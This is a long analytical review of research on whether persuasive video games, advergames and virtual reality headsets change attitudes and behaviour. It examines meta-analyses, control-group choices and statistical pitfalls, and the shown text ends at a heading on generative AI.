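According to the persuasion knowledge model, people respond differently once they recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of social media users who begin to question an influencer's recommendation when they learn that a company paid for it. Games may escape this scrutiny because people expect a game to entertain them.

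Geoff Kaufman and Mary Flanagan, who design games meant to reduce prejudice, have built a method on this idea called "embedded design". The designer mixes the message with unrelated material or uses a type of game that players don't associate with serious causes. In *A psychologically “embedded” approach to designing games for prosocial causes* (2015), they describe the method as a way to get around players' psychological defences. Designers could also use it to promote harmful messages.

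Their main example is Awkward Moment, a party card game in which players choose the best reaction to an embarrassing situation. In one experiment, 309 pupils aged 12 to 14 assigned jobs to pictures of three female and three male faces. Some did this after playing a version in which five of the twelve situations involved bias against girls, some after playing a version with none, and some before playing. Of those who had played the version with the bias cards, 58% made one of the women the scientist, compared with 18% after the neutral version and 25% before playing. The bias cards clearly had an immediate effect, but this comparison can't show whether mixing them with other cards helped.

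A second experiment, with 232 pupils, compared five bias cards with nine. This time the pupils drew a capital E on their own foreheads, and Kaufman and Flanagan counted an E that an onlooker could read correctly as a sign of taking another person's perspective. With five cards, 89% of pupils drew it that way, compared with 63% with nine and 29% after a different card game. Fewer bias cards worked better on this measure, but how someone draws a letter is weak evidence of their opinion of women in science.

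Kaufman and Flanagan came closest to testing concealment in a pilot study that changed one phrase. They told some groups that the game Awkward Moment was about "awkward social situations" and others that it was about "awkward social stereotypes". When the label didn't mention stereotypes, 57% of pupils made a woman the scientist, compared with 30% when it did. The study had only 20 groups. Its p-value was just under 0.09, which means a gap this large would appear by chance almost one time in eleven if the label made no difference. A similar pilot with their game Buffalo, in which players race to name someone who fits a random description such as "tattooed visionary", was also inconclusive, with a p-value just under 0.06.

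Kaufman and Flanagan overstate the evidence when they say these pilots confirm their theory. Pupils who heard the open label also found the game less fun and said their minds wandered more, so they may have been bored rather than defensive. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot gives another reason for doubt, because it shifted opinions far less than an open conversation did. A large trial in which disclosure made no difference would be strong evidence against the idea that concealment makes games persuasive.

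People do sometimes resist being told what to do. Kaufman and Flanagan cite research in which forceful messages about flossing and drinking less were less effective than gentle ones, largely because they made people angry. Psychologists call this reactance, a motive to defend one's freedom to decide. In a later essay, Flanagan describes sexual assault prevention programmes that may have worsened some participants' attitudes to women. A game can provoke reactance too, perhaps more than a leaflet does, because it can stop players from doing what they want. People who disagree with the Illinois Republicans about malpractice awards may resent a game that they can't win until they lower the limit on them.

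### Careful and shallow thinking

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message take the "central route" and weigh its arguments. Otherwise they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or how the message makes them feel.

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested how having a personal stake in an issue affects persuasion. They had 145 students listen to a case for making all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students believed the exam could start the next year, and others believed it was ten years away. Those who might have to take it responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class.

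A game could make players think more carefully about its message, or less. It might make a distant issue feel personal and so encourage careful thought, in which case a game with a weak argument should fail to persuade. Or it might keep players so busy with timers and controls that they judge the message by how much fun they are having. Mental load can also stop players from working out the game's rules, since a player who is concentrating on dodging obstacles may never notice what causes what.

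In experiments that Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock published in 1976, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, apparently because it interfered with the thoughts people would otherwise have had. An honest designer with good evidence should therefore want a calm game, while a propagandist with a poor case might prefer a frantic one. Researchers could test this by varying how strong an argument a game's rules make and how busy its players are. If strong and weak arguments persuaded equally well even when players had time and reason to think, the model would be a poor guide to games. The model is hard to refute, though, because its supporters can often explain a surprising result afterwards by saying that people took the other route.

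### Absorption and disbelief

People who are absorbed in a story may have little attention left for objections. If so, the most absorbed players should argue back least and change their minds most. Absorption may also keep players from dismissing a game as made up, since they may not stop to ask whether the story is true.

Kaufman and Flanagan tested two versions of a board game about vaccination that had identical rules but different stories. POX had a realistic story about the spread of disease, and ZOMBIEPOX had a zombie plague. Players of the zombie version reported more empathy for people with infectious diseases, and the researchers' statistical analysis linked this to greater enjoyment and absorption. The less believable story had the stronger effect, which suggests that disbelief is not the main obstacle to persuasion.

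That result has two limits. People were randomly assigned a version to play, but how absorbed they became was not randomized, so something else about the zombie version may have produced the empathy. And a player may be moved by a zombie plague and still see no reason to believe its infection rates. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers' beliefs moved towards those implied by a story about a murder in a shopping mall, whether it was labelled fact or fiction. The same may not hold for games with a visible score or dials, which can remind players that someone built them. If deeply absorbed players raised as many objections as bored ones, that would count against the absorption account.

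### Drawing the conclusion yourself

Bogost compares games to enthymemes, which are arguments that the audience completes. Psychologists who study self-persuasion similarly argue that people find reasons more convincing when they come up with them themselves, partly because they choose reasons that make sense to them and partly because they don't suspect their own motives.

In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk from a prepared outline while the others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the position argued in the talk than the listeners' did. On the third, there was little difference.

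Playing a game is only partly like giving a talk. The speakers had to find words for a position and improvise reasons for it, while someone who moves ten points into police patrols may be thinking only about the score. Players can also easily attribute their choices to the game's rewards rather than to their own views. Self-persuasion seems more likely in a game that lets players work out a pattern and explain it than in one that rewards them for repeating a move. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same game and telling only one of them its lesson at the start. If that group changed their minds just as much as the other, working out the lesson would have added nothing.

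## Do persuasive games change attitudes and behaviour?

On average, people who have just played a persuasive game hold views slightly closer to its message than people who haven't. The evidence that games change behaviour is weaker, and those changes often fade. Most of the trials tested health games on people who had no particular reason to resist them, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of a game about immigration or taxes.

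Much of this evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average. The meaning of that average depends on what the control groups did.

### Health games

DeSmet and colleagues (2014) pooled 54 studies in *A meta-analysis of serious digital games for healthy lifestyle promotion* and found a small effect on healthy behaviour (g = 0.26). The effect was slightly larger on factors that are supposed to lead to healthy behaviour (0.33), especially knowledge, and tiny on clinical outcomes (0.08). All of these gains lasted except the one in behaviour.

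Story-based health games have also improved behaviour, knowledge and players' confidence in their own abilities, in a pooled analysis of 22 studies.

*Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent review, covering 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants. The average effect was 0.66 standard deviations for knowledge (27 trials) and 0.50 for attitudes (16 trials). An effect of 0.50 would put the average player ahead of about 69% of the control group.

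The abstract misleadingly describes these as improvements over "traditional education". According to Huang and colleagues' table, the control group received no intervention in nine of the 16 attitude trials and only its usual treatment in two more. Only five trials compared the game with another form of teaching, such as a class or a website. The 0.50 therefore mostly measures the effect of a game compared with no intervention.

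Huang and colleagues also defined "attitudes" broadly, counting beliefs, perceptions and intentions. Some of the trials measured confidence, for example in recognising a melanoma or managing asthma. A game that makes people more confident about spotting skin cancer may be useful, but it hasn't persuaded them to accept a view they used to reject.

The results varied widely. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new game in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.42 to 1.43, so a designer who relies on the average could produce a game that does nothing or even backfires. Games played over several sessions had an average effect on attitudes of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for single sessions. Repetition may explain the difference, but games were not randomly assigned to one session or several, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

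These figures may also be imprecise. In Huang and colleagues' table, the entry for a Mexican game about diet and exercise reports better attitudes to sexual health, and the entry for a dental game for six-year-olds mentions HIV testing. In a virtual reality trial about autism, the attitude scores listed as "baseline" differ by almost a standard deviation between two groups of 51. Random assignment would almost never produce a gap that big, so these may be scores from after play. It isn't clear whether any of these mistakes affected the averages.

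Vaccination is the most contested subject in the review, and effects there were smaller than for cancer or chronic disease. In an American trial, 81 adults who used a virtual reality game became more confident in vaccines and more willing to have one than 81 who did nothing. In Singapore, 374 adults were given either a web game or ordinary web-based education, and attitudes improved in both groups with no significant difference between them. In an Italian trial with 92 adults, a vaccination app with game elements raised the intention to vaccinate but did not improve attitudes to vaccination, even though the control group received nothing.

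### Compared with what?

Research on exercise shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Gamification, which adds elements such as points and levels to an ordinary activity, differs from a persuasive game, but researchers test both in similar ways. *Evaluating the effectiveness of gamification on physical activity* gives an average effect of 0.58 against inactive controls, such as people on a waiting list, and 0.23 against active ones, including people in exercise programmes without game elements. The effect was 0.15 an average of 14 weeks after the programmes ended. For someone choosing between programmes, the 0.58 figure alone would make gamification look more than twice as useful as it is.

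Few persuasive games have been tested against the same information in another form. In 2014 Soekarjo and van Oostendorp searched for persuasive games and found 60, of which 45 had no published results about their effects. The only study that gave a control group matching information was Lavender's, which compared the game Homelessness: It's No Game with a written story and with no activity at all. Attitudes to homeless people did not change significantly in any of the three groups, although the players became more sympathetic than the others.

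Soekarjo and van Oostendorp's own experiment, which compared the energy game EnerCities with a slideshow, also found no significant advantage for the game, and neither group's attitudes improved significantly. The students already favoured saving energy, which left little room to persuade them. Players rated the information as less credible than the slideshow group did (4.8 versus 5.7 out of 7) and felt they had learned less. They also did not enjoy themselves significantly more. People may trust a plain slideshow more than a city-building game because the game looks invented, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

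Health campaigners have long put their messages into soap operas, radio dramas and community theatre. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 controlled studies of this approach in adults and found small to moderate effects, with the largest on knowledge and on people's confidence in their own abilities. Health games have effects of roughly the same size, and their effects on knowledge are also especially strong. Without trials comparing a game with a soap opera that carries the same message, there is little reason to think interactivity gives health campaigners a big advantage.

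### Games that sell products

Advertisers have a simpler aim than most makers of persuasive games. They want people to like a brand and buy it. In the early 1980s Budweiser had an arcade game called Tapper, in which players served its beer to customers. Budweiser pulled the game from American arcades after critics accused the company of advertising alcohol to minors. The White House later borrowed Tapper's rules for Supply Line.

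*The Gamification of Branded Content* (van Berlo, van Reijmersdal and Eisend, 2021) is the main meta-analysis of "advergames", games made to promote a brand. It covers 38 data sets and reports effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Playing an advergame correlated at 0.11 with liking the brand or intending to buy it, a standardised difference of about 0.22. The correlation with actual choices, such as which snack a child picked, was 0.16, a difference of about 0.32, but only nine data sets measured this.

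In 43% of the comparisons behind the 0.11, the control group saw another kind of advertising, such as a television commercial or a banner. In the rest, researchers compared players with people who saw no advertising, or with the players' own answers before the game. Van Berlo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of comparison. This is better evidence than most health games have, since it suggests that advergames can work at least as well as other forms of advertising.

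Players were less likely to recognise an advergame as advertising than people who saw ordinary adverts, and they remembered less about the brand. This fits the idea that games persuade partly because players don't notice the attempt to persuade them. But only seven data sets measured recognition, and an average across separate studies can't show whether the players who didn't recognise the advertising were the ones who changed their minds.

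Advergames can persuade without making an argument. One common explanation is that players enjoy the game and transfer some of that good feeling to the brand. If so, a cheerful political game might help its sponsor even if its rules have nothing to do with policy, as in much of the White House Arcade. These results are hard to apply to voters, however, because the average participant was under 12 in half of the data sets that gave ages, and the effect was weaker in older groups.

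### Do the rules themselves persuade?

None of these averages can show whether a game's rules persuaded players. A game also has pictures, words and usually a story, and comparing it with a slideshow changes several of these at once. To test procedural rhetoric, researchers have to change the rules and keep the rest of the game as similar as they can.

Jacobs, Werning and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural arguments of persuasive games*, had 241 participants each play one of four versions of My Cotton Picking Life, a deliberately dull game about forced labour in Uzbekistan. Jacobs (2019), in *The experience of procedurality*, describes how they modified the game. In two versions, they weakened the cotton-picking mechanic so that it made the original's point about the work less forcefully. One of these weak versions and one of the strong versions also made players spend more mental effort on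 other things.

Weakening the rules halved the game's effect on how intense players thought cotton picking was. This is the most direct evidence available that a game's rules can persuade players. All participants played a game about the same subject, so the topic alone can't explain the difference.

The experiment's result is narrow, though, because the attitude it measured is very close to what players do in the game, which is to pick cotton until they have had enough. Someone can be convinced that the work is exhausting without changing their mind about boycotting Uzbek cotton. The weak versions also shifted opinions, about half as much, perhaps because of the text and the subject, or because even a weakened form of cotton picking is tedious.

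The mental load made no detectable difference to how players processed the message. According to the elaboration likelihood model, busy players should have been less sensitive to the strength of the argument. The result could mean that the model doesn't apply to rules. Or it could mean that noticing a task is boring takes little concentration, in which case a game with a complicated economic model might produce a different result. With about 60 people in each group, the sample was also too small to reliably detect a difference in final scores between busy and less busy players unless it was very large, around 0.7 standard deviations.

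Jacobs also found that players who had more fun changed their attitudes less, while those who found the game meaningful changed them more. The more persuasive version of a game may therefore be less fun. People outside an experiment can close a boring game within seconds, so experiments in which participants agreed to play may overestimate the same game's effect on a public website.

In another experiment, Jacobs found no clear difference between the effects of a game that persuades through its story and one that persuades through its rules. The 262 participants, aged 15 and over, played either one of two games about dating violence or an unrelated commercial game. Another Chance relied on characters and a linear plot, while Power and Control let players try out behaviour and see what followed. Both changed some attitudes, including how acceptable players found angry behaviour. Jacobs takes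 this to mean that designers can choose either approach without losing impact, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the three groups were equal in size, the experiment would usually have missed a difference between the two games smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

Sicart's objection that rules mean little on their own also has some experimental support. For *The effect of procedural rhetoric and narrative content* (2025), researchers made a board game about alcohol addiction and varied its rules and its story. They concluded that players might not be able to work out the game's argument from the rules alone, and that the story was important in making the rules persuasive. This is compatible with the cotton experiment, because players of both the weak and strong versions were told that they were picking cotton in Uzbekistan. Rules seem to strengthen an argument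 once players know what it is about.

### Prejudice, poverty and history

Some researchers have tested games on subjects where players are more likely to disagree with the designer. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of how narrative games affect players' views of the topics they depict in *Video Games and Attitude Change*. The average effect was 0.24 for explicit attitudes, which people report when asked. It was 0.36 for implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that researchers try to measure indirectly, but this average came from far fewer results. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

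Implicit attitudes changed more when games gave players meaningful feedback and when they used stereotypes. The same methods can also make prejudice worse. Other experiments have linked stereotyped game characters to more negative views of the groups they represent.

One of the few tests on contested history used *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a Czech game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War. University XP's *Can video games change attitudes towards history* reproduces the abstract of the study, by Kolek, Šisler, Martinková and Brom. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of the expulsion, with an effect of 0.34 on general questions and 0.53 on more specific ones. At a later follow-up, the effect was still 0.44 on the specific questions but had shrunk to a non-significant 0.16 on the general ones. Players were especially likely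 to change their minds about whether the expulsion was fair, but their implicit attitudes did not change significantly.

The game seems to have had a fairly long-lasting effect on players' opinions of particular events, but little effect on their broader view. That may be enough for a propagandist, who might only need people to believe that a single expulsion or police shooting was unjustified.

In one study, participants spent 30 minutes playing *A Path Out* as a refugee escaping the war in Syria, while a control group played an unrelated game with similar mechanics. Those who played the refugee showed less prejudice against Syrian refugees, and more empathy for them, than the control group. Because the mechanics were similar, the difference probably comes from the subject and story rather than from play itself. The study therefore offers little evidence about procedural rhetoric, which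 is persuasion through a game's rules.

Spent is the best-known example of a poverty game that failed to persuade. It is a browser game in which the player has lost their job and tries to get through a month on $1,000. The psychologists Gina Roussos and John Dovidio found that playing it did not improve attitudes to poor people on average, and made some players' attitudes worse. They suggested that because players make all the decisions, the game can leave them thinking that people can control whether they are poor.

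If they are right, the game's rules conveyed a message that its designers did not intend. Spent's text and events describe bad luck and impossible choices, but careful players can win, so the game rewards good decisions. Someone reading the same story in a newspaper would have had no winning strategy to find. Making the game unwinnable could solve this, but players might then blame the game instead of poverty.

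### From attitudes to action

A few games have changed what people do. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp cite a trial in which patients who played Re-Mission, a game about cancer, kept to their treatment better. Another found that players of Squire's Quest ate more fruit and vegetables. *Impact of Serious Games on Body Composition, Physical Activity, and Dietary Change* reports an average effect of 0.61 on children's physical activity, from ten studies with 914 participants. But the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.19, so the true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

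Patients usually want to recover, and children usually have no objection to running around. Getting people to do what they already want to do, or what is fun anyway, is easier than getting them to act against their interests or beliefs through a game.

Two Swedish-designed energy games, Power Explorer and Power Agent, show how unreliable behavioural effects can be. Players of Power Explorer used less energy during the game and afterwards, while Power Agent's players used less during the game but increased their consumption once they stopped. They may have been saving energy to win, and had no reason to continue after the game was over.

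America's Army, a free recruiting game that the US Army ran until 2022, is the most ambitious attempt to use a game to influence a major decision. According to a widely repeated claim, credited to MIT researchers in 2008, the game gave 30% of Americans aged 16 to 24 a better impression of the Army and influenced recruits more than all other Army advertising combined.

Claims like this are weak evidence that the game caused anyone to enlist. Young people who download a free shooter made by the Army are probably more interested in the Army than their classmates, and a recruit who remembers the game fondly might have joined without it. To measure the game's effect, the Army would have had to promote it only in randomly chosen areas, then compare enlistment there with enlistment elsewhere.

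The game may still have worked. If a million people play and one in a thousand enlists as a result, the Army gains 1,000 soldiers. But a trial with 500 players would produce only half an extra recruit on average, so it would almost certainly detect no effect. The experiments in this field are far too small to detect effects of this size on rare decisions, such as joining an army or an extremist group.

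### What the trials leave out

Many trials in this field are small, which raises concerns about publication bias, where journals and researchers favour positive results. The evidence for it is mixed. Kolek and colleagues judged its impact negligible, and van Berlo and colleagues found no sign of it. Huang and colleagues found signs of it for knowledge, where smaller studies showed bigger effects, but said there were none for attitudes. However, their p-value for attitudes was 0.05, below the 0.10 threshold for concern they set in their methods section.

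Researchers may also report a study's results selectively. Huang and colleagues had some concerns about this in 14 of the 35 trials that randomised individuals, mainly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance or had reported some outcomes incompletely. If three-quarters of the persuasive games that Soekarjo and van Oostendorp found had no published results, the games that researchers tested may not be typical.

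Participants can also guess what researchers hope to find. After playing a game as a Syrian refugee for half an hour, most people will know which answers to a questionnaire about refugees seem kind, while people who played an unrelated game get no such hint. Some of the measured change in attitudes could therefore be politeness, which is one reason to prefer studies that test participants again weeks later or measure their behaviour.

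Almost all of these games also tried to persuade people of something their designers believed to be true and good. Researchers have studied games that train players to resist misinformation, but for ethical reasons very few have tested a game built to spread it. Advergames are a partial exception, because players often don't realise they are seeing advertising, and so is the experiment with inflated payouts in a gambling site's practice mode. Neither kind of study involved a political belief that the player already cared about, and the effect of a dishonest game on such a belief remains largely unmeasured.

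## Does virtual reality persuade more than a flat screen?

On average, headsets probably persuade people slightly more than flat screens do when both show the same content, at least in the first few minutes after use. The advantage depends heavily on what researchers compare and how they measure the result.

Interest in the question grew after 2015, when Chris Milk called virtual reality "the ultimate empathy machine" in a TED talk. Charities, the United Nations and headset makers have since paid for virtual reality experiences meant to make people care about refugees, homeless people or the climate.

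### Immersion, presence and embodiment

A headset is more immersive than a laptop because it blocks out the room, shows each eye a slightly different image and redraws the scene as the wearer's head turns. Designers hope these features will produce presence, the feeling of being in the depicted place. Researchers also study social presence, the feeling of being there with the people depicted.

Presence might persuade by making distant problems feel close. Many effects of climate change lie decades away or in other countries, but a headset can make someone feel they are standing on a melting glacier now. A virtual scene may also reduce mental effort by supplying details that people would otherwise have to imagine. Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018), in *Building long-term empathy*, point out that imagining another person's life is tiring, and that people fill the gaps with their existing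 stereotypes.

Embodiment means experiencing a virtual body, or just a pair of virtual hands, as one's own. It is strongest when people feel that the body belongs to them, that they control it and that they are located inside it. People may then take on some of the body's characteristics. The psychologists Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named this the "Proteus effect", and in their research, people with tall avatars behaved more confidently than people with short ones. A persuader could put someone in the body of a refugee or a police officer in the hope of making them more sympathetic to refugees or the police.

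Headsets clearly produce presence, but whether presence persuades people is less certain. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) pooled 25 comparisons of stories in more and less immersive media. Immersion had a strong effect on presence but only small effects on empathy and persuasion. It had no significant effect on absorption in the story, though only four studies measured that. In Herrera and colleagues' first experiment, social presence scores were not significantly correlated with attitudes or donations. Feeling present may help to persuade people, but large increases in presence seem to come with only small increases in persuasion.

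### What the averages compare

*Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality* (Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, 2022) reviewed 50 findings from 39 studies. Its main average uses only the 24 samples (1,878 people) in which everyone received the same content, some in a headset and others in a less immersive form such as video or text. *How good is “VR for Good”?* (Nikolaou, 2022), a thesis that includes the review, gives the headset's average advantage as 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). That would put the average headset user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

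Experiences that gave people a virtual body were no more persuasive than those that didn't. This comparison is across separate studies with different subjects and designs, so it can't rule out a benefit from embodiment, but it doesn't support the idea that headsets persuade because they give people a virtual body.

The largest review, *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025), reports an average effect about twice as high. It covered 85 headset studies, all about people at risk of exclusion or hardship, with 11,746 participants in total. The average effect was 0.44 in the 66 studies it took from earlier reviews and 0.36 in 19 newer ones. Four of those earlier reviews had reported averages between 0.21 (Boomgaarden and colleagues) and 0.46 (interval 0.33 to 0.59).

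However, the 0.44 figure combines several kinds of comparison, so it does not measure the advantage of a headset over a screen. Only 41 of the 85 studies compared a more immersive version with a less immersive one. Another 20 compared virtual experiences with each other, for example by giving white participants either a black or a white avatar, and 15 measured people before and after a virtual experience. A moving film about a refugee child would probably raise sympathy on any device, but in a before-and-after study the whole increase counts as an effect of the headset. Canet and Marin-Garcia also included empathy, which Boomgaarden and colleagues left out, and the average effect on empathy (0.48) was higher than on attitudes (0.38).

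Their separate averages for each type of comparison are more useful. The intervals in this table are approximate, calculated from the reported averages and p-values.

| Comparison | Average advantage | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headset vs ordinary screen | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| Headset vs screen on which viewers can look around | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.60 |
| Headset vs text | 0.45 | −0.67 to 1.57 |
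| Headset vs text, without three extreme results | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Phone in a cardboard viewer vs screen | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Virtual reality vs imagining or reading about someone's situation | 0.31 | −0.11 to 0.73 |

The headset's advantage looks smaller when people at a screen can turn the view themselves. Some of its advantage over ordinary video may therefore come from being able to look around, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

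One of the extreme results in comparisons of virtual reality with text came from a study of school bullying, where readers reported far more empathy than headset users. The victim was shut inside a toilet stall, so headset users never saw them, while readers could imagine them. Text can sometimes evoke more empathy because readers can imagine what a virtual scene's designer left out.

### Feelings, understanding and action

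Canet and Marin-Garcia separate emotional empathy (feeling for someone) from cognitive empathy (understanding how things look from their position). The average effect was 0.45 on emotional empathy (approximate interval 0.24 to 0.66) and 0.20 on cognitive empathy (approximate interval −0.09 to 0.49). The difference was not statistically significant, and two earlier reviews had found the opposite pattern. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that one short session may be too little to teach people another point of view, especially if they never quite feel they are in the other person's body.

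The average effect on behaviour, such as giving money or signing a petition, was 0.14 (approximate interval 0.02 to 0.26), based on only nine studies.

Subject matter made a bigger difference than any feature of the technology. Experiences about refugees had an average effect of 0.56, while those about homeless people, drinkers, drug users and transgender people averaged 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. Canet and Marin-Garcia think that participants may blame people in the latter groups for their own situation. If so, headsets work best when the audience is already inclined to sympathise, and are unlikely to do much against real disapproval.

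### Becoming homeless in a headset

Herrera and colleagues chose homelessness, a demanding test, for one of the most detailed experiments in the field. They randomly assigned 117 people to either a virtual reality experience of becoming homeless or a written version of the same story. The participant loses their job, sells their belongings and is still evicted. They sleep in their car until the police impound it, then spend the night on a bus, where one passenger may try to steal their backpack. Readers imagined how hard it would be to find a toothbrush in the car, while headset users had to look around and find it. Both versions took about 15 minutes.

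Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to sign a petition for more affordable housing and reminded them that the measure would raise their taxes. Forty-nine of the 60 headset users signed (82%), compared with 35 of the 57 readers (61%). The gap is about 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 36.

Oddly, the headset produced more signatures but no more support for the housing measure. The two groups rated their agreement with it almost identically, at 4.07 and 4.09 out of 5, and offered similar amounts to a homeless shelter. The headset may have made people more willing to act on an opinion they already held. The difference in signatures may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several outcomes and only some of them differed.

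Herrera and colleagues sent further surveys after two, four and eight weeks, which is unusually long for this field. On a nine-point scale of attitudes to homeless people, headset users were 0.17 points more favourable than flat-screen users immediately afterwards, 0.56 after two weeks, 0.40 after four and 0.28 after eight. The researchers conclude that the headset's effect on attitudes lasted longer, and their statistical model supports this. But the gap halved between the second week and the eighth, when both groups reported less favourable attitudes than on the first day. The researchers also didn't measure these attitudes before the experience, so the experiment can't show that either version improved them.

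Their second experiment compares headsets and screens more directly. It assigned 439 people to one of four conditions: a packet of facts about homelessness, the written story, the headset, or the same interactive scenes on a 39-inch screen with a keyboard and mouse. More headset users signed the petition than people who read the story or used the screen, although the three groups reported similar empathy and closeness to homeless people. Because the screen version had the same tasks and choices, this is good evidence that a headset can make an interactive scene more persuasive. It also makes it less likely that the first petition result was due to chance.

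Unlike players of the poverty game Spent, participants in this experiment can't win, because their choices don't change the story. For the same reason, the rules can convey little of an argument. The experiment tests the effect of being put in a situation more than the effect of discovering how a system works.

### Felling a tree and melting a glacier

In 2014 Ahn, Bailenson and Park tested whether cutting down a virtual tree would make people use less paper. In the first of two experiments, with 47 students, one group cut down the tree in a headset, using virtual hands, and the other read a description of it. The researchers then counted how many napkins each person used to help clean up spilled water. According to Nikolaou, the headset group used significantly fewer, although the two groups didn't differ in how strongly they believed that their own actions affected the environment.

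Counting napkins is a clever measure because few people would guess that it was part of the study. But the comparison group had read a text, so the result can't show that a headset works better than a screen. The second experiment, with 60 students, added a group who watched a video. Headset users came away believing more strongly that their own actions mattered, and Herrera and colleagues report that this lasted a week while the effects of the other versions faded. But those results came from questionnaires, so neither experiment compared the effects of a headset and a video on directly observed behaviour.

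Thoma, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing awareness of climate change with immersive virtual reality*, compared six ways of presenting the melting of Switzerland's Aletsch glacier. Their simulation compressed 220 years of melting into a few minutes. Three groups each saw a different version in a headset, either abstract, basic realistic or more polished. Three other groups watched a video of the simulation, read a text with screenshots or read the text alone. The researchers measured attitudes before and after, using three questionnaires and a test of automatic associations.

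Across all six groups, environmental awareness rose, while scepticism about climate change and people's sense of connection to nature stayed about the same. The headset groups did not differ significantly from the others on any of the four measures.

Thoma and colleagues still suggest that virtual reality is more likely to change attitudes, because awareness rose significantly among headset users but not among the other participants. This is a common statistical mistake. Suppose one group gains 3 points with a margin of error of 2, and another gains 2 points with a margin of 2.5. Only the first gain is significant, but the two differ by just 1 point. To show that headsets work better, researchers have to compare the gains directly, and in this study the gains did not differ significantly. With only 142 participants, the study could easily have missed an advantage as small as 0.21, so it doesn't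 rule out a benefit from headsets.

The abstract glacier seemed to raise awareness as much as the realistic ones did. If larger studies confirmed this, cheaply made scenes, including those made with AI, could raise awareness without being realistic.

### In someone else's body

Boomgaarden and colleagues also pooled nine samples, totalling 411 people, that compared seeing a virtual world through the eyes of someone from another social group with seeing it through the eyes of someone from one's own. Taking the other group's viewpoint led to more favourable attitudes to that group, by 0.54 standard deviations (interval 0.28 to 0.81). Participants wore headsets in both conditions, so the result shows that viewpoint matters, but not that a film or an ordinary video game would have done worse. In most of the samples, the attitudes measured were automatic associations rather than opinions that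 people would state or vote on.

The effect can reverse when the scene changes. Nikolaou describes several experiments in which white participants showed less automatic bias against black people after using a black avatar to exercise or cooperate on a task. But bias could increase when people used a black avatar in a job interview or a hostile crowd. In another study, a simulation of schizophrenia made participants want more distance from people with the condition, although combining it with a written empathy exercise gave better results.

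*Disrupting the "empathy machine"* notes that asking people to take someone else's perspective can also increase stereotyping outside a headset, especially if that person is a competitor. A well-meaning designer could therefore make prejudice worse, and a propagandist could do so deliberately by choosing a hostile scene.

### Would the advantage last outside the laboratory?

Novelty effects are hard to rule out because, in many of these experiments, one group used a medium they had known all their lives while the other may have put on a headset for the first time. Nikolaou found that few studies checked how familiar participants were with headsets. Excitement could make the message more persuasive, in which case virtual reality's advantage should shrink as people get used to the technology. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that novelty could instead weaken the message, because newcomers may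 pay attention to the technology or look the wrong way and miss something important. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving some participants several hours of practice beforehand.

Small studies add to the doubt. *System Immersion and Primary User Outcomes in Virtual Reality* (2026) charts 45 comparisons of higher and lower immersion, with a median of 64 participants and a median effect of 0.79. However, 26 of the 45 measured presence or immersion, which a headset would be expected to increase. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, and the largest, with 429 people, found an effect of only 0.14 on presence. Many participants in this field are also students. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's review, the average effect was 0.42 for students aged 18 to 25 and 0.29 for the general public, and the second figure, from nine studies, was not statistically significant.

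Most results come from studies that expose people to a scene for a few minutes and question them immediately afterwards. Among the studies that Boomgaarden and colleagues reviewed, the average virtual experience lasted seven minutes. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only answers that people gave straight afterwards. In one exception, Israelis who saw events from a Palestinian's point of view felt less threatened by Palestinians, and the researchers found similar effects five months later. One such study isn't enough to show that the effects usually last.

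As in trials of persuasive games, participants may guess which answers would please the researchers. In one experiment about the environmental impact of meat, headset users reported a stronger intention to eat less meat than flat-screen viewers did, but when the researchers offered food, both groups chose meat. Measures of what people do, such as whether they sign a petition or how many napkins they use, are therefore better, but few studies include them.

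Even if headsets had a reliable advantage, it would be weak evidence about games, because 45 of the 87 productions in Canet and Marin-Garcia's review were 360-degree videos, in which the viewer can look in any direction but can't move around or affect what happens. These videos had an average effect of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for computer-generated worlds, where people can usually move and act. The difference was not significant, and the two kinds of production often dealt with different subjects. Still, the review gives no sign that people are persuaded more when they can act in a virtual world than when they only watch one.

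Total impact also depends on reach, and far more people own a phone than a headset. Cardboard viewers, which turn a phone into a basic headset, are a cheap alternative, but their advantage over a screen was small and uncertain. Suppose a flat-screen game shifts each player's opinion by 2 points and a headset version shifts it by 3. If 100,000 people play the flat-screen game, the headset version needs about 67,000 players to have the same total effect. A campaign aimed at a large public would usually do better with the flat-screen version, even if the headset version persuades each player more.

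## What can generative AI build, and what does that change for a persuader?

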